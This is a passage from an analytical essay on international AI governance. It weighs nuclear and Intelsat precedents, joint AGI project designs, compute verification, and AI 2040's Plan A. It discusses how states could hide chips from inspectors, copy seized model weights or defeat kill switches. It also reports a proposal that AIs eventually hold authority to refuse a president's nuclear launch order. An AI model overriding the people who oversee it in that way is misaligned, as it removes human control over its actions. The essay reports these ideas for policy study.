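All three promised in May 1992 to join the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons. Belarus, which had suffered badly from the Chernobyl accident, raised few difficulties. Kazakhstan had been the site of more than 450 Soviet nuclear tests, and its people strongly opposed nuclear weapons. Its government also wanted Western investment.

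Ukraine bargained longest. Its parliament claimed ownership of the weapons in 1993, but Moscow still had the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers might have replaced the controls in a year or more, since Ukraine had built many of the missiles. But the country had no plant to maintain the warheads, its economy was collapsing, and Washington and Moscow wanted the weapons gone. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the warheads to Russia in exchange for reactor fuel, debt relief and at least $175 million in American help with dismantling.

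Ukraine also wanted protection. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, the United States, Britain and Russia promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action from the UN Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. American negotiators offered "assurances", not "guarantees", because they would not promise to fight for Ukraine.

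Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. Former President Bill Clinton said in 2023 that he felt terrible about having persuaded Ukraine to give up its nuclear weapons. But keeping them might not have saved Ukraine, because it would have been isolated and nearly bankrupt, and Russia could have attacked before Ukrainian engineers got the weapons working.

Belarus and Kazakhstan received the same assurances, and Russia has not invaded either of them. This suggests that Russia's policy depended on its relations with each country and very little on what it had signed. A country thinking of giving up advanced AI should therefore ask for more than a promise to consult. It needs protection that will still work if its partner's intentions change, which might be allied troops or equipment it can switch back on.

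### What leading states have conceded

Since 1946 the leading nuclear powers have accepted equal limits on their weapons, let rivals' inspectors into their bases, and worked together to keep other countries from getting the bomb. None has handed its arsenal to an international body. Of the ten countries that have built and controlled nuclear weapons, nine still have them.

Leading states have sometimes given up more than this suggests, and they may give up a great deal once they decide they don't need it. In 1972 the United States signed a treaty that tightly limited missile defenses, although it was arguably ahead in the technology, because it feared an expensive race that would leave it no safer. It withdrew thirty years later. In September 1991 the first President Bush announced the withdrawal of thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without waiting for a treaty, and Gorbachev soon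 announced similar cuts.

The evidence on joint control is also limited. After the UN talks of the late 1940s, nobody presented a leading power with a complete plan for handing over its bombs. Washington refused to share the decision to fire in the MLF, but its allies were asking for a say in a war, not for an end to national arsenals. The record is therefore fairly strong evidence that leading states refuse to let others use their most powerful weapons, but weaker evidence that they would refuse every form of joint control.

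The leading nuclear powers also made their concessions while keeping enough weapons to destroy any attacker. Joint control of AI would require a leading state to depend on partners for something it considered vital, which no nuclear power has yet agreed to do.

### Housing weapons and housing data centers

All three countries that housed Soviet missiles without the launch codes gave them up within five years, compared with one in ten of those that controlled their own. The three cases are not independent, because they all arose from the Soviet collapse and faced pressure from the same two powers. But the difference makes sense, because Ukraine, for example, had no working deterrent to give up, and trying to create one would have been expensive.

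A country that houses an American company's data centers would be in a similar position if the company kept the model weights encrypted and controlled the keys from abroad. The country could cut off the power or seize the buildings, but it couldn't run the company's best models. It would lose fairly little by accepting international limits on those data centers, and it could ask for money or cheap access to AI in return, as Ukraine asked for reactor fuel.

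Seized chips are more useful than seized warheads that are locked. Ukraine would have needed a year or more to make its missiles work, but a government that seized a data center could run any other model it had within days or weeks, unless the chips themselves were locked. So a country with a great many chips and a decent model of its own might bargain much harder than Ukraine did.

The United States is in a very different position from these countries because it has the companies, the engineers and the model weights as well as the chips. So the Ukrainian case is weak evidence about whether Washington would give up control. It is more useful for judging plans that put data centers abroad to reassure other states. If only Americans can operate or disable those data centers, the host countries will have about as much control over AI as Ukraine had over its missiles.

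## Proposals for a joint international AI project

Since 2023, several groups have designed joint AI projects in some detail. They disagree about who should own such a project, how its members should vote, and whether anyone else could build advanced AI. Each project would need a way to stop a country from seizing the machines on its own soil.

### One laboratory for the whole world

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most sweeping design. A treaty would set up a single, highly secure laboratory and bar everyone else from training advanced models. Member governments would order cloud-computing companies to refuse training runs above a fixed size, and would block sales of AI chips to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. All members would share the benefits, starting with scientific results such as new medicines. Only vetted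 researchers could work in the laboratory. They would first try to build systems that they could prove safe and that were about as capable as GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and would attempt more capable ones only if this succeeded.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ computing operations per training run, which they would lower over time as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year. At that rate, about 5 × 10²¹ operations in October 2026 would achieve what took 10²⁴ three years earlier. Lowering the limit 200-fold to match would bring many more companies and universities under the ban, so it would become harder to enforce every year.

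Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rules and leave political feasibility aside. They imagine that the United States and a few other countries would first ban large training runs at home and later build a treaty on those bans. This would require the leading state to stop before its rivals had promised anything, much as Gromyko's plan did in 1946.

### A CERN for AI

CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments run together, has inspired several less drastic plans. Bostrom uses "CERN for AGI" to mean a project that Western allies, or perhaps most of the world's governments, would own and operate jointly. *Building CERN for AI*, a 2025 plan from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, proposes a smaller, mainly European project. EU countries and partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada would supply much of the €30 to 35 billion needed in the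 first three years. A board of national representatives would set strategy and leave daily decisions to the managers. Companies could advise the project but not control it. Sensitive work would take place at a central site, and universities and other partners would do the rest.

The European project would restrict access to its models as they became more dangerous. The laboratory would publish the weights of its early models, license later ones to approved companies, and eventually keep the weights to itself and sell only access to the models. The Centre for Future Generations has also suggested that RAISE, an EU plan to support AI in science, could become the research hub.

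In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China that have substantial AI resources. They estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent and the EU 5 percent. They think the bridge powers could still build leading models if they pooled their chips and chose their research directions well. They note that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries outside the United States and China. But this count includes people who have moved to American companies, whom the partnership would have to persuade to return.

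Neither plan requires the United States to give up anything. Each would add a competitor, so competition would still be unrestrained without an agreement on limits. The plans could matter more as bargaining tools. Forethought suggests that America's allies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI", named after the European company that challenged Boeing, unless they got a share in the American project.

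### Intelsat, 1964 to 2001

Intelsat is a rare case in which a leading state could have built a system alone, chose to share it, and later accepted less than half of the votes.

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead in human spaceflight, but the United States had a large lead in communications satellites. President Kennedy wanted a victory in space and chose a global satellite network as one of his projects. The telephone company AT&T was already planning its own network, which would have served mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress instead created COMSAT, a private company with three directors appointed by the president, to build a global system with other countries. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in August 1964.

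Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes Intelsat's voting rules. Each country's votes depended on how much it was likely to use the system, which gave the United States about 60 percent. Its share would fall as more countries joined, but never below 50.5 percent. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 percent on top of the American votes, so the United States had to win over at least some Europeans. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5 percent after sixty days of deadlock. Canada, Japan and Australia together had exactly 8.5 percent, so with their help the United States could eventually go ahead without Europe. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

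Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, and its network reached every inhabited continent in 1969. That year members began negotiating permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973. The agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. COMSAT had lost its management role by 1979, and members gained a procedure for setting up their own regional systems. Intelsat later lost business to those systems and to fiber-optic cables, and its members privatized it in 2001.

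### Why the United States accepted a smaller share

The United States agreed to renegotiate in exchange for quick and favorable terms in 1964. It cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellites. It wanted satellites that stay above a fixed point on the Earth, because poor countries could use them with simple ground stations. Once those satellites were working, later votes mattered less. Everyone also expected the American lead in technology to shrink.

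Sharing served American foreign policy as well. The government wanted to win over developing countries in its contest with the Soviet Union, and imposing a network on them would have been poor propaganda. The government also needed other countries to allow ground stations and set aside radio frequencies. No ally forced it to share. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology.

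The United States gave up little through Intelsat that it needed for its security. Its armed forces had separate satellites for secret communications, and in 1964 its government controlled the rockets that launched Intelsat's satellites. So Intelsat is good evidence that a leading state will share a valuable commercial technology for political reasons, but much weaker evidence that it would share a technology that could decide who wins a war.

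The bargain also worked because American power was likely to fall. The Europeans could accept poor terms in 1964 because they expected to be in a stronger position when the talks reopened. If AI speeds up AI research, the leading state may be far stronger by the time an AI agreement is due for renegotiation, and could refuse to renegotiate. Forethought notes that growing dominance would make the United States less willing to trade later influence for early control.

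### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's plan for AI resembles Intelsat's interim agreements of 1964. The United States would own 52 percent of the project, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Countries that followed the project's rules would receive 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent, though companies would get no votes.

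The project would hire one or more existing AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Members would need the project's permission for any training run of their own above 10²⁷ operations. Non-members that respected this limit would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to the AI, while those that ignored it would lose all trade in AI products. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

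The founders would hold 67 percent of the shares, just over the two-thirds of the votes needed for major decisions. The other members could not block a decision that all the founders supported, even by voting together. Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. But China's vote would matter only when the founders disagreed, which makes the offer unattractive for the second-strongest country in AI.

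Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) proposes limiting other countries' influence to a few decisions so that the United States might accept the project and it could move quickly. Those decisions include which goals the AI should have, so the influence could be important. But it would matter little if the United States could take the machines whenever it lost a vote.

### What a host could seize

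Suppose five countries build a joint AI project and each hosts a fifth of the compute. If one of them sends soldiers to seize the data center on its territory, it gains 20 percent of the compute and the other four keep 80 percent. If that site was running the project's best model, the host may also gain a full copy of the weights.

Under the balance of plants that Lilienthal's consultants proposed, a country that seized a uranium plant would have gained nothing it could copy, and the others would have had about a year to respond. By contrast, a country could start using the AI within days of seizing one of the five data centers.

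If the full project could run 100,000 AI researchers, the host could now run 20,000 and the other members 80,000. By Ho and colleagues' central estimate, four times as much compute is worth about nine months of progress in algorithms. The other members would therefore probably pull ahead again, but the host would start level with them and could add any chips its own companies owned. Forethought's plan would put half of the compute on American soil. If the United States seized it, the other eight founders together would have no more compute than the United States, even before counting the chips of American companies outside the project.

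### Remedies for seizure

| Remedy | Does it limit the compute a host gains? | Does it keep the host from using the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Sites in five countries | Yes, to a fifth of the total | No |
| Weights split among members | No | Yes in storage; in use, only if the chips protect them |
| Shared right to shut down | Yes, until the host breaks the locks | Only if the chips erase the weights first |
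| Mixed staff | No | No, but it gives a warning |
| Neutral territory | No, if there is only one site | No |

**Several sites.** Bostrom argues that a government is less likely to seize a company's assets if many of them are abroad and out of its reach. This is true of chips but not of the weights if every site has a full copy, because each new site is another place to steal them from.

The project could encrypt the model's weights and divide the key into five pieces, one for each host, so that any four pieces would unlock the weights and three would reveal nothing. No host could unlock the weights alone or stop the other four from using them. But chips have to decrypt a model to run it, so a host that seized a working data center might be able to read the weights from the machines, unless the chips could protect their contents from people with full access to the building.

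The project could also spread the running model itself over the five sites, so that each performs a fifth of the calculation and none ever holds all the weights. This would be slow. If data took a tenth of a second to travel from each site to the next, a model that writes one short piece of text at a time would need half a second per piece, or about eleven minutes for a thousand-word answer. The sites could work on many answers at once, but AI researchers that relied on long chains of reasoning would still fall far behind a rival's. Losing any site would also stop the whole model unless the project kept spare copies.

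**Shared shutdown.** If any of the nine founders' leaders could trigger Forethought's kill switches alone, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so for a bad reason, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 9 percent a year. An alternative would let each founder destroy only the chips it owned, which the United States might find easier to accept. A host could also defeat an ordinary kill switch by cutting the cable before the signal arrived.

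Bostrom describes a version that avoids both problems. Each member would regularly send a coded message, and the data centers would run only while enough messages arrived. With nine members and a minimum of four messages, any six members could stop the machines by withholding their messages, but no member could do so alone. Cutting the cable would also shut the machines down, because the messages would stop arriving. The host would still have the building, though, and its engineers could try to alter the chips to run without the messages.

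**Mixed staff.** Foreign engineers would notice if the host country seized the project, and could refuse to work for the host. Their refusal would slow the host down while the project still needed people, but would have little effect once AI was doing most of the research. Bostrom also warns that staff from many countries would make espionage harder to prevent.

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest hosting the project in a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise and good relations with both the United States and China. A small neutral host would have less to gain from seizing the project, since it would have few AI chips outside the project and every great power would oppose the seizure. But if the whole project were in one place, a stronger country could capture or destroy it in a single raid.

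Dividing facilities among several countries, the old remedy for uranium, still works for chips, but it doesn't stop a host country from copying the model weights. Only encryption and a shared shutdown mechanism address that risk, and both depend on hardware that can resist a government with skilled engineers and plenty of time. Without such hardware, the project would have to trust its hosts not to copy the weights.

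Bostrom's model of a company with shareholders around the world relies partly on politics to prevent a government seizure. Wealthy and influential Americans would own shares, so they would oppose a takeover by their own government. Algon (2025), in *Open Global Investment*, compares this model with the others and judges that a CERN-style project would increase the risk of seizure, while the effect of an Intelsat-style one is hard to predict. Algon also reports the criticism that the US government may be unable to promise credibly not to take the company over. Shareholders might well stop a president who wanted the profits, but they would probably have less influence over one who thought the country was about to lose a war.

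### A joint project as a world government

A joint project with a monopoly on AGI could become the singleton that its members wanted to prevent. Forethought accepts that this might happen but argues that a single country in the same position would be worse. Few leaders of democracies want to become dictators, and each member would insist on protection against the others. If each of the nine founders' leaders had a 10 percent chance of wanting to seize power through the project, a project under one of them would carry a 10 percent risk. If six had to agree, and their motives were independent, the risk would be less than 0.01 percent.

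This protection covers only decisions that need the consent of six founders. The United States would make ordinary decisions alone, so an American president who wanted to misuse the project would try to do it through those decisions. The rule also doesn't protect other countries from all nine founders acting together. The project would promise not to use AI to violate those countries' sovereignty, but nobody outside it would be strong enough to enforce the promise.

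A narrower monopoly would reduce the danger. Forethought suggests limiting only the most dangerous abilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and leaving companies free to build other AI. It isn't sure that this is technically possible, since a model that writes excellent software already has much of the ability needed to do AI research.

### Rivals left outside

Bostrom points out that a joint AGI project modeled on CERN or Intelsat would have a monopoly only if all capable countries also agreed to give up their own projects, and he doubts that they are willing to. The Soviet Union launched a rival to Intelsat in 1971. It stayed small, partly because most Soviet long-distance communication was domestic, but China would almost certainly care more about competing in AGI than the Soviet Union did about competing in satellite communications.

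Forethought's project is meant to use larger training runs to get so far ahead that it could slow down at dangerous moments. To Beijing, this could look much like an American bid for dominance with allied money. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and such a project might prompt it to race. In the earlier invented example of a state choosing between sharing and racing, the leader would accept terms worth 90 to itself and 20 to the follower once the race carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe, but the follower would accept them only if that risk were above 36 percent.

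Forethought proposes rewarding countries that stay within the limit and cutting off those that don't. That could work well for countries with little chance of building AGI themselves, but it is less likely to work for China, which has its own models and would be relying on its rivals to keep supplying it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes combining a US-led partnership with allies, an international AI agency, and an agreement to control the spread of advanced chips. Inspections and chip controls might contain a rival for a time, but an agreement with China would then depend more on mutual limits than on the joint project.

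### What the leader would gain

According to figures from Martinet and colleagues, the United States has five times as much AI compute as China. At the rate Ho and colleagues give for progress in algorithms, that lead is worth about eleven months. Adding all of the EU's compute would extend it by only about two weeks. Merging American companies would help much more. If three companies held equal shares of all American compute, a merger would give them three times the compute each had before, a gain worth about seven months. But the US government could arrange that merger without foreign partners.

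Allies have more to offer in the supply of chips. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that manufacturers need for the most advanced chips, and other allies supply other essential parts. Forethought suggests that these allies could promise to supply the project first, or threaten to withhold supplies and sell to China instead. This gives them more leverage than the Europeans had in 1964. They would have less if the United States built up its own industry or already had enough chips to reach AGI. Forethought also concedes that such threats seem very unlikely today.

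Partners could also share the cost. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue, and in a joint project the United States would pay only a little over half of that. The saving would appeal to a president who thought of AI as a technology like electricity or the internet. A president who expected an intelligence explosion would worry less about money and more about sabotage, war and the loyalty of suppliers, and might offer allies much more. Forethought thinks a joint project is more likely under the second president, but that a president is more likely to hold the first view. The second president would also have more to lose by sharing, and might decide that a national project was safer.

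## Proposals for mutual limits on national AI projects

Under mutual limits, each state keeps its own machines, so there is no danger of a host seizing shared ones. But each state has to know what its rivals are doing with theirs.

Most proposals limit the computation used to train a model, because chips are much easier to monitor than ideas. A draft treaty that MIRI proposed in 2025 would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips into a monitored site. Sixteen H100s running all year perform roughly 2 × 10²³ operations, so the largest unmonitored cluster allowed would need about five years to reach the limit.

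The most detailed proposal is Plan A in *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The plan would let AI advance, but slowly and under inspection. Both proposals depend on the same verification steps.

### Counting chips

New chips would be relatively easy to track. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, writes that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design advanced AI chips, and only a few factories make them. Inspectors at TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China could count the chips produced and follow each shipment to its buyer. In *The Closing Window*, a MIRI study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) adds that the memory and the manufacturing machines also come from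 a handful of suppliers. A secret chip factory would therefore be very hard to equip.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Inspectors would start from sales records, which smugglers don't keep. Nobody outside China has a good count of the chips smuggled there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China through 2025 in violation of American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the AI compute in China.

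An agreement would make China's chips easier to count, because China would have to declare them, and smuggled chips in declared data centers would then be included. The AI Futures Project thinks inspectors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, so the missing 1.5 percent would be about 30,000. In a year, those chips could perform roughly 4 × 10²⁶ operations, about 400 times MIRI's limit. Counting chips could therefore rule out a secret project on the scale of the leading companies, but not a smaller one that still seriously violates a strict treaty.

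### Inspecting data centers

Each state would then declare its data centers and let the other side's inspectors in. The inspectors would check the chips against the declared list and install seals and cameras so that nobody could move or alter them between visits. Barnett also proposes that manufacturers build location tracking into new chips, which would stop working unless they securely reported their location.

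Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion in June 2026 that the Federation of American Scientists had mapped the construction of a large data center in the United Arab Emirates from freely available satellite images. Such images show buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not what the chips inside are computing. They also don't show what is inside a military base that draws a lot of power for other reasons.

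Military data centers may be the worst problem at this step. A state could refuse to admit inspectors even if it was complying, for the reason Coe and Vaynman give, and its rival would have to guess whether it was. Barnett cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other into nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are a fair precedent for inspecting missiles, but inspecting a military data center could reveal secrets that counting missiles does not.

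### Checking what the chips do

Inspectors also have to distinguish training from inference, which is the running of a finished model. Banning both would disrupt businesses far more than banning training alone, because they depend on inference every day.

One approach is to limit the speed of connections between small groups of chips in a data center. Thousands of chips training a large model together must constantly exchange huge amounts of data, while a few chips can answer a customer's question by themselves. If inspectors allowed only slow connections between the groups, the site could still serve customers but would be very bad at training large models. The limit would be less effective if developers learned to train well over slow connections.

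Another approach is recomputation. A device on the network records what goes in and out of the chips, and the operator declares what work the chips did. Inspectors pick pieces of that work at random and repeat them on chips they trust. If 1 percent of the declared work were false and inspectors repeated 500 pieces, they would have a 99 percent chance of repeating at least one false piece. This catches only false declarations, so inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time, memory and electricity to catch work the operator never declared.

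Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot of this system on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Amodo builds such equipment, so it has an interest in the field, and a pilot on one rack falls far short of verifying a site with 100,000 chips run by a hostile government. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test racks and publish the results, including the failures. Alexander reports that the technology for Plan A would take one or two years to get ready. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risk, told Shapira in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that the technology to confirm confidently that China had stopped does not exist today.

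Verification tools aren't ready partly because too little money and effort has gone into them. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, aren't sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they still want the US government to speed up work on verification so that it has the option of a slowdown. If governments needed a deal before the equipment was ready, they could unplug the chips. Inspectors could easily confirm that the chips were off, but all the income from inference would be lost.

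### Searching for hidden projects

Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared chips. They could watch for unexplained electricity use, suspicious purchases, and well-known researchers who stop publishing or move to a remote town.

People are probably the weakest point of a secret project. If a project employs 200 people and each has a 0.2 percent chance a year of telling a foreign government, the chance that at least one does so is 33 percent in the first year and 98 percent over ten years. Barnett notes that few researchers can advance the most capable AI, so their absence would be noticeable, and that inspectors could interview them regularly. Relying on people to reveal a project will work less well as AI takes over research and fewer people are needed. With 20 people instead of 200, the chance over ten years drops to 33 percent.

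*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) assesses which agreements states could verify and finds both technical and political barriers. The political barriers look harder to remove. Engineers may well build a good network recorder by 2028, but the Chinese army would still have to agree to let Americans install it.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence around 2030 if nobody intervenes, and thinks the result would be human extinction or a tiny group controlling everyone else. Plan A, written as a year-by-year story, is the project's recommendation for avoiding both outcomes.

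ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarizes a report's timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to pause development of new models but keep using existing ones. Most other countries join them in a consortium by 2030. From then until 2035, the countries raise the permitted level of AI in steps to that of the best human experts. They keep it there until 2039, while researchers work out how to build AI that is reliably honest and well-meaning, and how to prove it. The countries allow superintelligence only after that.

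Existing companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would still train the models, in data centers that both governments could audit. The two governments would raise the limit on capability at the same time. All AI research would be public, so that every country could see what the others were attempting, and dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders.

Plan A is therefore designed to make power over AI more multipolar. Forethought's joint project would try to get far enough ahead of everyone to slow down safely, whereas the AI Futures Project wants nobody to be ahead. It doesn't expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to use it to proceed cautiously. The plan also aims to keep any country from pulling far ahead economically. If the American economy grew by 150 percent a year and China's by 100 percent, after ten years the American economy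 would be about nine times as large relative to China's as it was at the start. So the countries would confine AI-driven growth to special zones that they all monitor.

The plan consists mostly of mutual limits, as earlier sections define them. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarized it for 80,000 Hours, note that it has no single global regulator and that each state regulates its own companies. Other countries would get access to the AI, data centers on their soil and a share of the wealth, but little say in decisions. The chip supply is an exception to mutual limits, because the United States and China would control it jointly.

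The plan's final stage would require much more of governments. Around 2040, once people are very sure that AIs are trustworthy, governments would give them final authority over nuclear weapons, so that an AI could refuse a president's order to launch. In the 1960s, the United States would not share the decision to launch even with its closest allies.

Alexander openly states the plan's largest assumption, which is that America makes only good decisions in the story while every other country behaves as it naturally would. The authors argue that China would agree because it shares many American fears and is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. That is plausible, and it matches the earlier invented example, in which the follower was easy to persuade. But the plan just assumes that the leader would agree. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares this part to a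 fairy tale.

### Would a hidden project win?

China or the United States might sign Plan A and secretly keep the 1.5 percent of chips that inspectors can't find. The AI Futures Project gives a secret program using those chips less than a 10 percent chance of staying hidden and advancing fast enough to win. Alexander says it would need more than a decade.

That estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a dangerous training run needs all of a country's chips when the deal begins, a project with 1.5 percent of them could do an equivalent run in the same time once algorithms are 67 times more efficient.

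| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the hidden project can do the run | Chips needed after ten years for a run that now takes 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 10.4 | About 1,700 |
| 3-fold | 3.8 | 2 |
| 6-fold (central estimate, Ho and colleagues) | 2.3 | Less than 1 |

A hidden project would take a decade only if the deal held algorithmic progress to around 1.5-fold a year, far below the recent rate. Plan A tries to slow this progress, and its limits on chips would help if most advances need large experiments, as some of its defenders believe. But its rule that research must be public would help a hidden project, which could read every discovery.

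After the plan appeared, one critic called for a much stricter rule, under which only researchers with security clearance could learn about advances, Chinese officials would work inside American laboratories and Americans inside Chinese ones, and anyone who spread the knowledge would go to prison. The AI Futures Project replied that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. Secrecy would also leave the two governments, the states most able to exploit an extremely efficient method, free to use it. Although terrorists wouldn't know the method, each government could secretly run it on a small number of chips.

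Another reader objected that China could benefit from signing the deal and cheating even if its secret project fails, because the deal would still slow America down. This is true, but the deal would slow China's declared companies by the same amount, and China would risk losing it if anyone discovered the project. The objection mainly shows that China has good reasons to sign, so America could infer little about China's intentions from its signature alone.

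### How Plan A could end

According to Alexander, the biggest danger of going slowly is that the agreement collapses first. New START lasted fifteen years, and the United States stayed in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran for less than three. If the chance of collapse were 5 percent a year, the total chance would be 40 percent over ten years and 72 percent over twenty-five.

If the deal collapsed, the race that followed could be worse than the present one. Suggestions for further work on *Plan A* discuss a criticism by Tom Davidson, who compares the chips that the deal leaves underused to dry tinder. Countries would have built enormous data centers during the 2030s while a ceiling kept them from training the best models those data centers could support. Without the ceiling, they could train such models very quickly. Dozens of companies would also be starting from about the same position, compared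 with a few today. The plan's defense is that by then researchers would have spent years on safety, and no state would start with a lead worth fighting over.

Under the proposal, each side would also be able to destroy the other's compute, an arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction. It resembles MAIM but adds an agreement and inspectors. This fixes one weakness of MAIM, because each side would know where the other's chips were and what they were being used for. A government that threw out the inspectors and began a forbidden training run could expect to lose its data centers.

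The threat of mutual destruction deters an open breach, but it works much less well against hidden chips and makes a small secret reserve more tempting. Suppose China has hidden 30,000 chips, the United States has hidden none, and each destroys everything the other has declared. China would then have the only large AI cluster in the world until somebody rebuilt. Reagan and Gorbachev faced the same problem at Reykjavik.

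Plan A appears alongside four alternatives, B, C, D and S. Under Plan D, the United States keeps racing and reaches superintelligence around 2031. Plan S is a halt meant to last more than 25 years, which the scenario concedes might be better than Plan A. One contributor to the scenario prefers a variant that builds far fewer data centers and lets research continue, on the theory that a chip shortage could by itself provide 15 to 30 more years. This variant would leave less computing power for a race if the agreement collapsed, but it would also give up much of the growth that is supposed to make Plan A popular.

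### Treaties to ban superintelligence

MIRI's draft treaty would halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely, and it sets no date for that. It would limit training runs, monitor chips, and restrict research that makes AI more capable in general or makes it easier to train a model across many small sites. People could keep using today's models.

Countries might try to cheat, but MIRI argues that the treaty would make large secret projects hard. Because the limit is low, a site with 1,000 undeclared chips would be a clear violation, as a private uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. But the treaty would also forbid a great deal of harmless work. Inspectors would have to police research as well, and a violation there may involve only a few people working out ideas.

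Miotti's simpler proposal, published in Persuasion, is for the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then work with other countries on an international ban. Members would monitor the chip supply and use sanctions, export controls and shared intelligence against any outsider that tried to build superintelligence. In 2023 Miotti helped design MAGIC, the plan for a single world laboratory. The new proposal keeps that plan's prohibition but drops the laboratory, so states would be giving up a technology that none of them has yet.

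A leading state would give up less under a ban on superintelligence than under joint control, but it would still give up a lot if it expected to get there first. A treaty that restricted only systems far beyond human ability might also take effect too late to stop them.

American politics is another obstacle, because treaties need the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. Harris calls a treaty with China a non-starter for that reason. He and his brother Edouard, who interviewed arms control negotiators, expect a deal only after an AI disaster that kills large numbers of people, when Trump and Xi might negotiate directly. The equipment to verify such a deal would need to exist beforehand.

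### Limits on who holds AI, and on how states use it

Some proposals would leave the leading states' AI projects largely alone. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Richard Jordan and Robert Trager argued in 2025 that non-proliferation combined with norms of use has the strongest precedent of any international arrangement for powerful military technologies. Under this arrangement, the states that have the technology keep it from spreading and agree on how they may use it.

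Under an AI version of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States and China would keep the most advanced systems, and other states would agree not to have their own in return for access. This would suit both countries, as the original treaty suited the nuclear powers. It might also be easier to police than nuclear energy, because a country that uses a model over the internet never holds the weights, as it would hold a reactor it had bought, and the supplier can cut off its access. Other countries might refuse because they would depend on the supplier in this way.

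Non-proliferation would also require most Chinese AI companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models. It would do little to limit competition between the two leading states, which creates most of the danger of a race.

In September 2026, two participants in a long-running dialogue between American and Chinese experts published proposals on norms for using AI. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposes allowing only humans to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would forbid AI to decide on the use of nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems by itself. Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human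 control", so that both governments understand the term the same way in any agreement they sign.

Neither government has endorsed these ideas. The proposals include no inspections, and inspectors would probably struggle to check compliance, since a military could change its software the day after a visit. But each state has its own reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war, so both might keep to the rules without much checking. The rules would reduce the risk of accidental war and leave both countries free to build whatever AI they liked.

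### Standards without inspectors

Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs* on December 3, sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI at present. He proposes an arrangement that governments could set up within months, modeled on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which fights money laundering. The G7 countries created FATF in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It judges whether each country's laws and regulators are adequate, without sending inspectors into banks, and puts countries that fall short on a gray list or a black list. Banks then avoid the listed countries, because a mistake could lead to billions in fines and the loss of access to dollars. FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards.

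A similar body for AI might require countries to ban models that pose serious biological risks, to make companies accept outside testing, and to allow AI to improve itself only under strict supervision and with a way to stop it. Members could refuse to trade in AI products, chips or chipmaking equipment with countries that didn't comply. It would be easy to check whether a country had passed the required laws, because laws are public.

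Those laws would not guarantee that companies comply. Trager suggests that the body could get some evidence of compliance from cloud-computing companies and from information that developers share, but a government that wanted its own secret project could pass good laws and exempt itself. The body would therefore be much better at stopping careless companies than at restraining a determined state.

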